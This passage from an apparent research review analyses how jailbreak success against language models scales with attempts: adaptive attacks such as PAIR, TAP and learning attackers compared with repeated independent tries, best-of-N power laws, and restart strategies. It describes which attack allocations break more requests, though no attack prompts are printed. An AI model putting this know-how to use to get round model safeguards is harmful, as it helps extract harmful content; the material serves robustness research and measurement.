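With M = 4, for example, ten repetitions have an 89% chance of success. The researchers summed this chance over all 100 requests and compared the total with the success of the adaptive runs after the same number of steps. Repetition did better at every number of steps from two to ten.

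If anything, the comparison is biased against repetition. The formula's value rises more and more slowly as M grows, so random errors in M lower the estimate on average. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 40% of the time, but the formula's estimate from 20 runs averages only about 34%. When M is zero, the formula gives no chance of success, however many times the attacker repeats the step.

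The result can also be read as a statement about when to restart. If an attacker restarts every run that hasn't succeeded after t steps, the expected total number of steps until success is E[min(T, t)]/P(T ≤ t), where T is the number of steps a run would take without a cutoff. With a cutoff of one step, this is 1/p, where p is the chance of success at the first step. Suppose that after every number of steps up to ten, an adaptive run is at least as likely to have failed as the same number of independent repetitions of the first step. Then for any cutoff from two to ten, the adaptive run takes at least as many steps on average as the repetitions and is no more likely to succeed. The expected total is therefore at least 1/p, so no cutoff from two to ten is better than one step.

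Kramár and colleagues showed this for the total over 100 requests, so a longer cutoff may still be better on some requests. But because they compared the two methods on the same requests, differences in difficulty between requests cannot explain the result. The result is therefore some of the best available evidence that the chance of success can fall during a run on a fixed target.

However, a falling chance of success does not always produce a heavy tail. If an attack has a 20% chance at the first step and a 10% chance at every later one, the best cutoff is one step, but the survival function still falls exponentially. The chance may fall because the attacker writes worse prompts when it can see its earlier failures. Ten steps are too few to tell whether the chance would have kept falling.

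The researchers also tried to improve the adaptive attack by using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly revise programs or text, to find better instructions for the attacker. This raised the success rate of a single step from 20% to 26%, but repetition still did better. In another version, the attacker also saw three randomly chosen successes and failures from other runs. This version beat repetition by a negligible margin, but was more complicated and expensive.

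Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, reached a related conclusion by dividing an attacker's computation between improving a prompt and sampling responses to it. They tested five attacks on four open models. Most attacks spent nearly all their computation on the prompt; one well-known gradient-based attack used less than 0.01% on its single final response. Sampling more responses raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points without increasing total computation. Many common ways of improving the prompt had little effect on how harmful the responses were. On more robust models, though, the attacker had to improve the prompt extensively before extra samples were worth the computation.

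Comparisons that don't include repeated independent attempts are harder to interpret. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an attack succeeded on 86% of targets within five conversational turns but on only 35% with one, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and use of the model's earlier replies. If each attempt had a 35% chance of breaking any target, five independent attempts would break 88% of targets, slightly more than the adaptive attack did. But if half the targets had a 70% chance of being broken on each attempt and the rest could not be broken, five attempts would break only about 50%.

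The two overall rates therefore cannot show whether the conversation helped. Kramár and colleagues could tell for their attack because they ran it repeatedly on each request. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, makes the more general point that one method may appear better than another merely because it has a larger search budget.

### Early successes on recent models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The benchmark had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity, fraud and child safety. An open model without safety training wrote the attacks. When an automatic scorer flagged a response as a possible success, five judge models from different companies examined it. The response counted as a success only if at least four judges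 found it harmful.

Two of the attacks use feedback. PAIR rewrites a prompt after each refusal, here for up to 12 iterations in eight parallel streams. TAP grows a tree of prompts, here to a depth of three, and keeps only the promising branches. A third attack, PAP, rewords the request once using persuasion techniques. A fourth applies fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
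|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The PAIR tests covered only some of the requests. The tests of Fable 5.1 also used a different attacker model, so its higher rates may partly reflect a stronger attacker.

Most successes came early. In the study's breakdown of TAP by step, the first step produced 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. These shares are approximate because the totals differ from the 393 and 685 successes in the main results. PAIR's successes against Opus 4.8 were more spread out but still concentrated in the first two iterations. Franco concludes that spending more computation on deeper searches brings diminishing returns.

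Across all requests taken together, the chance of success per step fell. Against Fable 5, about 3.2% of searches succeeded at the first step, and an average of about 1.5% of the remaining searches succeeded per step over the next two. If the tree started from a single prompt, as it normally does, the later steps also tried more prompts than the first, so the chance per prompt fell even faster.

A heavy tail on each request could cause this decline, but so could a mixture of easy and hard requests. If 7.7% of the requests had a constant 41% chance of being broken at each step and the rest could never be broken, the search would have about 247 successes at the first step and 479 by the third. Those totals almost exactly match the figures for Fable 5, even though no vulnerable request would have a heavy tail.

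The way the models refused requests makes such a mixture plausible. Fable 5 gave no response to about 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that got a response, the success rates were 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 may have blocked some requests however the attacker worded them, and three steps would be too few to distinguish these from requests that would eventually have worked.

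A search with a looser limit shows a different pattern. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), which describes a training method for making models safer, reports the number of conversational turns in 998 successful attacks. The average was 3.08 turns, with 289 attacks succeeding on the first turn and the longest taking 19.

A constant chance of success at each turn would produce about this range, so the range does not by itself indicate a long tail. If the turn counts of 998 attacks followed a geometric distribution with a mean of 3.08, about 324 attacks would succeed at the first turn and the longest would typically take about 19 turns. But the data cover only successful attacks, and including any that failed after many turns would make the tail longer.

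### Searches that gain from later steps

The value of later steps depends partly on the feedback an attack receives. An attacker learns from a refusal that a prompt failed, but little about how close it came. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave their attack a numerical loss measuring how unlikely the target model was to begin its answer with a particular compliant opening. One model compared prompts with lower and higher losses and described what seemed to make the lower-loss prompts work better. Another used this description to revise the instructions for writing prompts. The attack kept a pool of its best instructions, so it could return to earlier ones when a revision didn't help.

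The researchers ran this loss-guided attack and PAIR against Llama 2 for 15 iterations each, using the same attacker model. The loss-guided attack made 37% of its successes after the third iteration, compared with 11% for PAIR, or just two jailbreaks. On a version of Llama 3 hardened against jailbreaks, 57% of the loss-guided successes came after the third iteration. The researchers observe that PAIR tends to drift away from the original request after a few refusals, which could explain why its chance of success falls during a run.

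A search with a constant 28% chance of success at each iteration would also make 37% of its successes after the third, so the 37% figure alone does not show that the attack improved as it went on. The loss is stronger evidence of improvement, since on average it fell until about the tenth iteration. When the researchers reversed the order of the prompts shown to the feedback model, the success rate dropped, so the attack must have been using the information in the ranking.

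An attack can also build on earlier attempts by changing the attacker model itself. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided a budget of 120 prompts per target into rounds. After each round, they adjusted a small set of the attacker's weights to make it more likely to write prompts like the highest-scoring ones so far. They reset these weights for every new target. For comparison, the same attacker wrote 120 independent prompts without these updates.

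The learning attacker succeeded on 72.4% of targets on average, compared with 55.9% for independent sampling. Hu and colleagues combined three ways of writing prompts with four target models, and learning helped in all 12 combinations, by 9 to 23 percentage points. In one combination, independent sampling needed about 17 times as many prompts to reach the same success rate, though the researchers do not claim this multiple for the others.

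The learning attacker also broke between 23% and 69% of the targets that independent sampling had missed. A second round of independent sampling would probably have broken some of these too. For example, if each prompt has a 0.5% chance of working, 120 prompts will all fail 55% of the time, and at least one of another 120 will then work 45% of the time. The overall gain from 55.9% to 72.4% avoids this problem because it includes every target.

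The budget of 120 prompts does not include the extra computation the attacker needed to update its weights, or the further queries to the target model that part of the scoring required. The method's success rate also depended on its settings. One combination succeeded on 66% of targets, compared with 49% for independent sampling, but two other ways of dividing the 120 prompts into rounds succeeded on only 46% and 50%.

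PAIR and TAP, which use feedback without learning, did much worse. Each had a lower success rate than independent sampling in all 12 combinations, with averages from 5.2% to 24.5% across the four target models. This agrees with Kramár and colleagues, but the gap may exaggerate the disadvantage of adaptive search. In five of the 24 comparisons, PAIR or TAP did worse than a single ordinary attempt. A search that starts with that attempt and counts any success should do worse only by chance, so differences in the initial prompts or in how the searches chose their final prompt may have contributed.

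Continuing a run therefore helps when the attack gets informative feedback and can use it. Its chance of success may then rise for a while, and restarting too soon would lose progress. The tails of solver runtimes also depended on the method, so we can't infer the tail of every adaptive attack from PAIR.

### An experiment that could measure the tail

The language model studies show that the chance of success can fall or rise during the first few steps, but not how often a run on a fixed target takes hundreds or thousands of steps. Only the image study made thousands of runs on each target, and it stopped them all at the same early point.

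| Study | Runs per target | Maximum length of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues, MNIST | 10,000 | 200 steps |
| Kramár and colleagues | 20 | 10 steps |
| Franco, TAP | 1 | 3 steps |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | 1 | 15 iterations |
| Hu and colleagues, learning attacker | 1 | 120 prompts |

A direct test would run an attack thousands of times on each of many fixed targets and let every run continue until it succeeded. The runs would need independent random seeds and could share no information. Researchers could then plot a separate survival function for each target, to remove the effect of differences in difficulty between targets. They should include attacks that build on earlier steps, such as PAIR, and attacks that learn. Best-of-N doesn't need this test, because its attempts are independent.

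In practice the runs would need a limit, because some targets may be impossible and, if the tail is heavy enough, the mean run length is infinite. The limit should be far above the typical run length, as it was when Gomes and colleagues allowed their solvers up to a million backtracks. A run that reached the limit would count as censored.

The experiment would take a lot of compute but would be manageable for small open models. With 50 targets, 2,000 runs on each and an average of 100 steps per run, it would take 10 million steps. At 500 tokens (short pieces of text) per step, that is 5 billion tokens, fewer than Beyer and colleagues generated for their study. If only one run in 200 reaches a certain length, 2,000 runs would include about ten that long, whereas 20 runs would probably include none.

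Judging errors would be a greater problem here than for solvers or image classifiers. If a judge wrongly accepts one failed response in 1,000, even a run that could never succeed will appear to succeed after about 1,000 steps on average. This would make a heavy tail look exponential at the run lengths the experiment is meant to measure. Researchers would need to check apparent successes, especially late ones, and continue any run that the judge had ended by mistake.

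Each target's survival function would show whether very long runs are more common than an exponential distribution predicts. The same data would give the expected search effort for every restart cutoff, including one step. Attack runs would resemble those of the backtracking solvers if restarting after a few steps greatly reduced the effort on most targets and the survival functions stayed nearly straight on log-log axes over several orders of magnitude. If the chance of success fell after the first step but then levelled off, restarts would still help, but the tail would be exponential.

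## How differences between targets produce a heavy tail

The success rate of best-of-N over a whole benchmark keeps rising slowly for thousands of attempts, even though the number of attempts needed to break any one target follows a geometric distribution. The heavy tail across the benchmark comes from differences in difficulty between targets. The evidence for this kind of heavy tail is much stronger than the evidence for heavy tails within single attack runs.

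### Published best-of-N results

Hughes and colleagues tried best-of-N on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each attempt randomly changed the characters in a request and sampled one response, which a language model judged. They stopped attacking a request after the first success or 10,000 attempts. They checked every apparent success by hand and accepted answers that gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

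The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1 | 85.1 | 94.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8 | 84.8 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 74.4 | 88.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2 | 62.7 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4 | 41.6 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1 | 29.6 | 49.7 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date. The figures for the smaller budgets are also probably a little too high. The researchers estimated them by shuffling the recorded attempts on each request many times. Recording normally stopped at the first success, so shuffling moves that success to about half its true position on average.

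Even so, the rates rise far more slowly than they would if every request were equally difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 33.5% of the requests within 50 attempts. If every request had the same probability of success per attempt, that probability would be about 0.8%, and 1,000 attempts would get answers to 99.97% of the requests. The measured figure was 62.7%.

The order in which the attack succeeded on different requests also shows that some are harder than others. If all requests were equally hard, repeating the attack would produce an unrelated order. Hughes and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds and found rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Correlations between different models were typically 0.6 to 0.8, but only 0.3 to 0.5 when one of the models was a Llama model with a defence called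 circuit breakers, so this defence seems to have changed which requests were hard.

### Exponential on each target, a power law on average

Hughes and colleagues found that their curves roughly followed the formula −ln(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b). When the success rate is near 100%, −ln(ASR@N) nearly equals the share of targets still unbroken, so the formula describes a power-law tail.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out why this is puzzling. On a single target, where each attempt succeeds with probability p, the negative logarithm of the chance of success within N attempts is about (1 − p)^N for large N. This falls exponentially, yet the average over many targets follows a power law.

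The heavy tail comes from how p varies across targets. After N attempts, the attack has broken nearly all the targets with p well above 1/N and hardly any of those with p well below it. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of targets with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks slowly as N grows, so does the number of unbroken targets.

A simple case is a benchmark where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the targets shows that the share still unbroken after N attempts is exactly 1/(N + 1), a power law with b = 1. The attack breaks half the targets on the first attempt, yet the mean number of attempts is infinite. Removing the 1% of targets with p below 0.01 reduces the mean to 4.7 and cuts the share still unbroken after 1,000 attempts from about one in 1,000 to one in 23 million.

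Schaeffer and colleagues prove two theorems that make the connection exact. Let f(p) be the density of p across targets, and let Γ be the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

- If f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) for small p, then −ln(ASR@N) approaches C × Γ(b) × N^(−b) as N grows.
- If −ln(ASR@N) approaches A × N^(−b), then f(p) must approach (A/Γ(b)) × p^(b−1) as p goes to zero.

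The converse needs mild conditions, including that f is reasonably smooth near zero and that no group of targets has p exactly zero. The theorems mean that only the hardest targets determine the exponent. With b = 1, the density near zero is flat, as in the example above. With b below 1, it rises without limit as p approaches zero, so very hard targets are more common.

These targets also determine whether the mean time to success is finite, since the mean over the benchmark is the average of 1/p.

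### The fitted exponents

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data on the 159 HarmBench requests and fitted an exponent, b, for each model. The last column of the table below, calculated from b, gives the factor by which the number of attempts must grow to halve −ln(ASR@N).

| Model | Fitted b | Growth in attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.492 | 4.1 times |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.448 | 4.7 times |
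| GPT-4o | 0.395 | 5.8 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.312 | 9.2 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.303 | 9.9 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.256 | 15 times |

The paper labels Claude 3 Opus as "Claude 3.5 Opus", apparently by mistake. All the exponents are below 1, so the mean number of attempts would be infinite if the power laws continued forever. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rates follow a clean power law.

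The researchers also checked their explanation by estimating b in two ways. They fitted a line to the success rate over the whole benchmark and separately fitted a distribution to the values of p on individual targets. If differences in p produce the power law, the two estimates should agree. For the jailbreak data, they agreed only roughly.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the sampling procedure caused the gap. Because the attack stopped at the first success, p for each request had to be estimated from little more than the number of attempts it took, which is a very noisy measurement. If p is 0.01, the first success has about a 10% chance of coming within 10 attempts and about a 10% chance of taking more than 230.

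Mathematics problems gave a cleaner test, using data from Pythia, a family of small open language models, with 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems whether or not earlier attempts had succeeded. Here the two estimates of b agreed closely. The exponents ranged from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest, so larger models gained more from each increase in attempts. Repeated attempts at a varied set of tasks can therefore produce a heavy tail even when nobody is attacking the model.

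Llama 3 8B, a small open model, did not follow a power law, because its −ln(ASR@N) fell faster than any power of N. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack broke this model on every request within the budget, so no request had a p close enough to zero to produce the tail. Hughes and colleagues report a 94% attack success rate on what appears to be the same model, after rejecting false successes, so the reanalysis may be missing a few hard requests.

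The same thing must eventually happen on any benchmark where every target can be broken. A finite set of targets has a smallest p, and once N is well beyond 1 divided by that p, the unbroken share falls exponentially. A power law can hold only up to that point. For most models in the table, the point either lies beyond 10,000 attempts or does not exist because this attack can never break some requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood all attempts on about 35 of the 159 requests, and the data cannot distinguish a p of one in 50,000 from zero.

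It is less clear why p is distributed this way. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include tasks with a range of difficulties, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form neat power laws. If they are right about benchmark design, the exponent depends on the choice of requests as well as on the model and the attack. Adding very hard requests to a benchmark would lower b without any change to the model.

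### A worked example with the Beta distribution

The Beta distribution is a common model for a probability that varies from case to case. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), where α and β are positive numbers that set its shape. Near zero the second factor is close to 1, so the density behaves like p^(α−1), and the theorems give a power law with b = α. The exact survival function is also easy to derive:

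1. A target with success probability p survives n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. Among the targets still unbroken, the density of p is therefore proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β+n−1). This is again a Beta distribution, with β + n in place of β.
2. The mean of a Beta distribution is α/(α + β). The share of unbroken targets that fall at the next attempt, which is the pooled hazard rate, is therefore α/(α + β + n).
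3. The share that survives the next attempt is 1 minus this, or (β + n)/(α + β + n). Multiplying these shares together for every attempt so far gives the survival function.

S(n) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1).

For large n, the hazard rate is about α/n. Summing α/n over many attempts gives roughly α × ln n, so ln S(n) falls by that amount and S(n) falls like n^(−α). The full approximation is

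S(n) ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × n^(−α).

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beta distribution to predict success at large budgets from small tests. It includes a simulated benchmark with α = 0.4, close to the exponent fitted for GPT-4o, and β = 4. The average p is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, but half the targets have a p below 4%, and about 12% have a p below one in 1,000. The approximation becomes S(n) ≈ 1.69 × n^(−0.4), which gives 26.8% of targets unbroken after 100 attempts, against an exact value of 26.4%.

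The next table compares this mixed population with one in which every target has the same p of about 9%. In the average number of attempts, each unbroken target counts as having used the whole budget.

| Budget per target | ASR, mixed targets | ASR, equal targets | Average attempts, mixed | Average attempts, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 41% | 61% | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% | 40 | 11 |
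| 1,000 | 89% | 100% | 170 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 100% | 700 | 11 |

A test with one attempt per target could not distinguish the two populations. With 100 attempts per target, the attack breaks nearly all the equal targets but fails on more than a quarter of the mixed ones.

Among the mixed targets, the median number of attempts to success is 18. One target in ten takes more than about 1,170 attempts, and one in a hundred takes more than about 370,000. The mean is infinite because α is below 1.

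The mixed population is still easier to attack than the real models were. Its success rate at 10,000 attempts is slightly above that of GPT-4o mini, the weakest model in the earlier table. One reason is that a Beta distribution allows any p up to 1. In the real data, the largest p was often only about 0.1 or 0.01, so Schaeffer and colleagues added a parameter for the maximum p.

The average number of attempts is a poor measure of how hard the mixed targets are. For equal targets, it settles at 11 and stays there, whatever the budget. For mixed targets, it rises from 40 to 170 to 700 as the budget grows from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. The average over a budget of N attempts is the sum S(0) + S(1) + … + S(N − 1), which for a Beta distribution equals

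((N + α + β − 1) × S(N) − (α + β − 1))/(1 − α).

When α is below 1, this grows like N^(1−α). With α = 0.4, each tenfold increase in the budget raises the average about fourfold. Two teams that tested the same model with different budgets would report different average search costs, and neither average would estimate a true mean because the distribution has no finite mean.

The average depends on the budget even when the unbroken targets are left out. Over successes alone, it is about 18 attempts with a budget of 100, 74 with a budget of 1,000 and 290 with a budget of 10,000. The median over all targets is more useful because it stays at 18 for any budget large enough to break half of them.

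### Why the pooled chance of success falls

In the mixed population, the attack breaks 9% of targets at the first attempt. Among targets that survive 10 attempts, it breaks an average of 2.8% at the next. This hazard rate drops to 0.38% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. As with Vaupel and Yashin's released convicts, the rate falls because the easy targets leave the group first, while each target's p stays the same.

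The attacker learns something about the target from each failure, but the failure doesn't change the target. A target that has withstood 1,000 attempts is probably a hard one, and it has about an even chance of withstanding another 4,700.

Fertility researchers use the same model for the time couples take to conceive. *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction* traces it to the demographer Bongaarts. Each couple has a fixed chance of conceiving in each menstrual cycle, and these chances follow a Beta distribution across couples. The longer a couple has tried without success, the lower their estimated chance in the next cycle, even though their actual chance may not have changed.

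*Time to Pregnancy* adds a small group of couples who cannot conceive without treatment. In attack research, the equivalent is targets with p = 0. The success rate then levels off below 100%, and Schaeffer and colleagues' theorems no longer apply to the whole benchmark.

This decline differs from the one Kramár and colleagues found within adaptive attacks on the same requests. To confirm that p stays constant under best-of-N, researchers could keep making attempts after the first success and check whether later attempts on the same target succeed as often as earlier ones.

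### Why restarts cannot help

Restarts cannot shorten this tail, because every best-of-N attempt already uses fresh randomness. An attacker facing a target with p = 0.0001 needs 10,000 attempts on average, whether or not they restart every 50 attempts.

The restart formula is valid for the pooled data only if each restart also draws a new target. In that case, with a cutoff of one attempt, the expected number of attempts in the mixed population is 1/0.09, or about 11, compared with an infinite mean without restarts.

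Fresh randomness does matter within best-of-N. When Hughes and colleagues took altered text requests that had succeeded once and sent them again, the model gave a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. Some altered versions of a request therefore work better than others, and p is their average success rate.

Suppose 1% of the versions of a request work 30% of the time and the others never work. An attacker who draws a new version for each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.003 per attempt and needs 333 attempts on average. An attacker who picks one version at random and keeps resending it has a 99% chance of never succeeding. Best-of-N avoids this by drawing a new version for each attempt. The remaining heavy tail comes from differences between requests, and the attacker can shorten it only with a method that raises p for the hard requests.

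### One particular target or any target

The number of attempts an attack takes also depends on whether the attacker needs one particular target or would accept any of them. In the mixed population, an attacker who wants the answer to one request, chosen without regard to its difficulty, must be prepared to make up to about 370,000 attempts to be 99% sure of success.

An attacker who would accept any answer can try each request once and move on. Each attempt succeeds 9% of the time, so this attacker needs 11 attempts on average and 49 to be 99% sure of success. The number of attempts follows a geometric distribution, which has no heavy tail, because the attacker never stays with a hard request. If every request had the same success probability p, the two attackers would need the same number of attempts.

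Attackers who want many different answers also do better by spreading their attempts across many requests. In the mixed population, 1,000 attempts on one request have an 89% chance of producing an answer. Spreading those attempts over 100 requests, with up to ten on each, would produce about 41 answers, and making one attempt on each of 1,000 requests would produce about 91. Most of these answers would be to the easiest requests, so they would be of little use to someone who wants a particular hard one.

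The success rate for a single attempt therefore describes the risk from an attacker who would accept any harmful answer much better than the risk from one with a specific goal. When Hughes and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each of the 159 requests once, unchanged, it answered one (0.6%). An attacker who wanted any harmful answer could have got one with at most 159 plain questions, while about 35 of the requests still failed after as many as 10,000 altered attempts each.

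## Whether the measured curves are power laws

The infinite averages in the previous section depend on the power laws continuing forever, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Three accounts compete to explain the same kind of best-of-N data:

- The unbroken share of targets follows a power law with a fixed exponent.
- The unbroken share starts as a power law and then falls exponentially.
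- The exponent keeps rising as attempts accumulate, because the difficulty of targets has a lognormal spread.

The accounts differ in how many targets have a per-attempt success probability p very close to zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, adds a second case to the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues on power laws. In that case, the density of p near zero vanishes as fast as exp(−c/p^α), for positive c and α, and the unbroken share falls faster than any power law. The lognormal density vanishes more slowly than that but still faster than any power of p, so it also rules out a fixed exponent. In the remaining account, the density is zero below some minimum p.

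### A fixed power law

Under a fixed power law, some targets are extremely hard at every scale of difficulty, so each tenfold increase in attempts breaks the same fraction of the remaining targets.

The main evidence for power laws is that they predict success rates fairly well over short ranges. Hughes and colleagues fitted them to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text attacks. But the predictions were consistently too low for the models that the attack broke most often, and the curve for GPT-4o bent slightly downwards on log-log axes.

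The Beta law of Feng and colleagues has a similar bias. They used 100 attempts per target to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, but nine of the 12 predictions were too low and two were too high. A small error in the success rate can also be a large relative error in the share of targets that remain unbroken. In one case the law predicted that 3.6% would remain unbroken, and the measured share was 1.3%. A curve that gradually steepens would produce errors like these.

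### A power law that turns exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, added adversarial text to harmful requests and sampled many responses to each. They call this prompt injection, although the text is part of the attacker's own request. Without the added text, the unbroken share followed a power law. With it, the share on some models fell much faster, roughly as

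S(N) ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The exponential factor appears when every target's p is at least some minimum, p_min. Every attempt then breaks at least that fraction of the remaining targets, so the unbroken share contains the factor (1 − p_min)^N, which equals e^(−μN) with μ = −ln(1 − p_min). If p_min is zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains.

If p_min is 0.001, for example, the exponential factor is still 0.90 after 100 attempts, and the curve looks like a power law. After 10,000 attempts the factor is about 0.00005, and the curve falls much faster than a power law. The change happens at around 1/p_min attempts, which is 1,000 in this example.

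Halder and colleagues explain the minimum with a model from physics. In it, a language model's possible responses form clusters, some of them unsafe, and adversarial text shifts probability towards the unsafe ones. A weak shift leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong one gives every request an appreciable chance of an unsafe response.

The experiments in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* fit this description. The curve for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, bent strongly under attack, while the curve for a stronger model, labeled GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, stayed nearly straight. The tests covered models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, two standard collections of harmful requests and two ways of generating the added text, with broadly similar results.

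### A lognormal spread of difficulty

Marco Biroli's *Escaping Alignment*, published in September 2026, describes each attempt as a jump over a barrier between safe and unsafe responses. An attempt succeeds with probability e^(−E), where E is the height of the barrier. Part of the height is fixed by the request. The rest depends on the random variation the attacker tries, and matters less when the model's output is more random. Averaging the success probability over variations gives each target a single value, p, and therefore a single effective barrier, E = −ln p.

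Biroli assumes that the parts of the barrier vary between targets in such a way that E is close to normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ (this μ is unrelated to the one in Halder's formula). That makes p lognormal. The rising exponent follows in three steps:

1. After N attempts, the unbroken targets are mostly those with p below 1/N, which means E above ln N.
2. When ln N is well above μ, the share of a normal distribution beyond it falls roughly like exp(−(ln N − μ)²/(2σ²)).
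3. The local exponent is the downward slope of the curve on log-log axes at a given N. Differentiating the logarithm of that share with respect to ln N gives a local exponent of about (ln N − μ)/σ², which grows without limit.

Biroli tested five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on up to 400 harmful requests each. In the main experiments, Biroli made 100 random variations of each request and sampled 300 responses to each variation. Separate runs on two Qwen models used 10,000 variations with one response each. Most variations added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, which an attacker can do only with access to the model's internals. A smaller test, in which characters in the request were changed at random as in the work of Hughes and colleagues, gave the same kind of distribution with different fitted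 values.

On the smaller Qwen model, the local exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at between 100 and 1,000. Biroli found no levelling off, which is evidence against a fixed power law. The rise from 0.1 alone would not be, because the local exponent of a Beta law with parameters α and β also starts near zero. At N attempts it is about αN/(α + β + N), which levels off at α as N grows.

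The larger Qwen model gives a clearer test because no single target accounted for more than half of the unbroken share until after 5,000 attempts. The table shows its local exponent under two automated judges, Granite Guardian and the stricter HarmBench classifier.

| Attempts | Granite | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
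| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The exponent rose by a similar amount at each step, whereas a Beta law's exponent would rise by less and less as it approached its limit. The lognormal doesn't fit perfectly either. With the mean and spread that Biroli fitted to the Granite labels, it matches the measured local exponent of 0.49 at 100 attempts but gives about 0.95 at 1,000, compared with a measured 0.74. Only about 30 of the 400 targets should remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, so chance could explain some of the gap.

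Biroli also fitted the barrier model and the Beta law to the data from the first 100 variations and compared their predictions for up to 10,000. The barrier model's average error in the base-10 logarithm of the unbroken share was 0.09 on both Qwen models, which means its predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average. The Beta law's average error was 0.22 on the smaller Qwen model and 0.29 on the larger one, and an error of 0.29 is a factor of nearly 2. The barrier model also did better with the stricter judge, and on requests that Biroli had left out of the fit under stricter labels.

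This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that a small test can reveal that shape, because the fit used 30,000 responses per target (300 to each of 100 variations), three times as many as the runs it predicted.

The experiments also suggest that the spread in difficulty comes largely from safety training. In the version of the larger Qwen model without safety training, σ was 0.32 and a typical attempt succeeded about half the time. In the trained version, σ was 1.76. Training therefore made requests harder to get answered on average, and made some much harder than others.

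Biroli's other experiments support the idea that the barrier depends on the variation. Steering the random noise in a direction that should lower the barrier raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, while steering it the opposite way cut the rate to 2.2%. But the shape of the best-of-N curve depends on how the effective barrier varies between targets, which these experiments do not test. The results also may not apply to the strongest models, which are much larger and have additional safeguards.

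### The effect of a finite set of targets

Any finite set of breakable targets eventually gives an exponential curve, as happened with Llama 3 8B in the analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues. With P targets, the unbroken share approaches (1/P)(1 − p_min)^N, because the hardest target eventually contributes nearly all of it. Here p_min is the smallest p in the set.

Biroli argues that this explains the exponential turn. On the smaller Qwen model, with Granite as the judge, the hardest of the 400 targets had a p of about 1 in 111. The curve followed the lognormal prediction up to roughly that many attempts, then dropped below it as the local exponent climbed from about 2 to about 100. When Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the targets, each subset's curve turned exponential when its hardest target began to dominate, which happened later in larger subsets.

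The argument is a plausible alternative to Halder and colleagues' account but does not refute it. It can explain why adversarial text made the curve exponential on the same set of requests. The text raises p on every target, including the hardest, so 1/p_min may fall from far beyond the budget to well within it. The argument can also explain the difference between weak and strong models, since a stronger model's hardest targets may still be beyond the budget.

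Biroli did not reanalyse Halder's data or repeat Halder's attacks. Those attacks used GCG and AutoDAN to write the adversarial text. Both methods are iterative, and Biroli says the barrier model does not describe iterative attacks. A curve that turns exponential on one benchmark has two possible explanations. Strong adversarial text could leave no request with a p below some minimum, even in an unlimited set, or the turn could occur because any finite set of requests has a smallest p.

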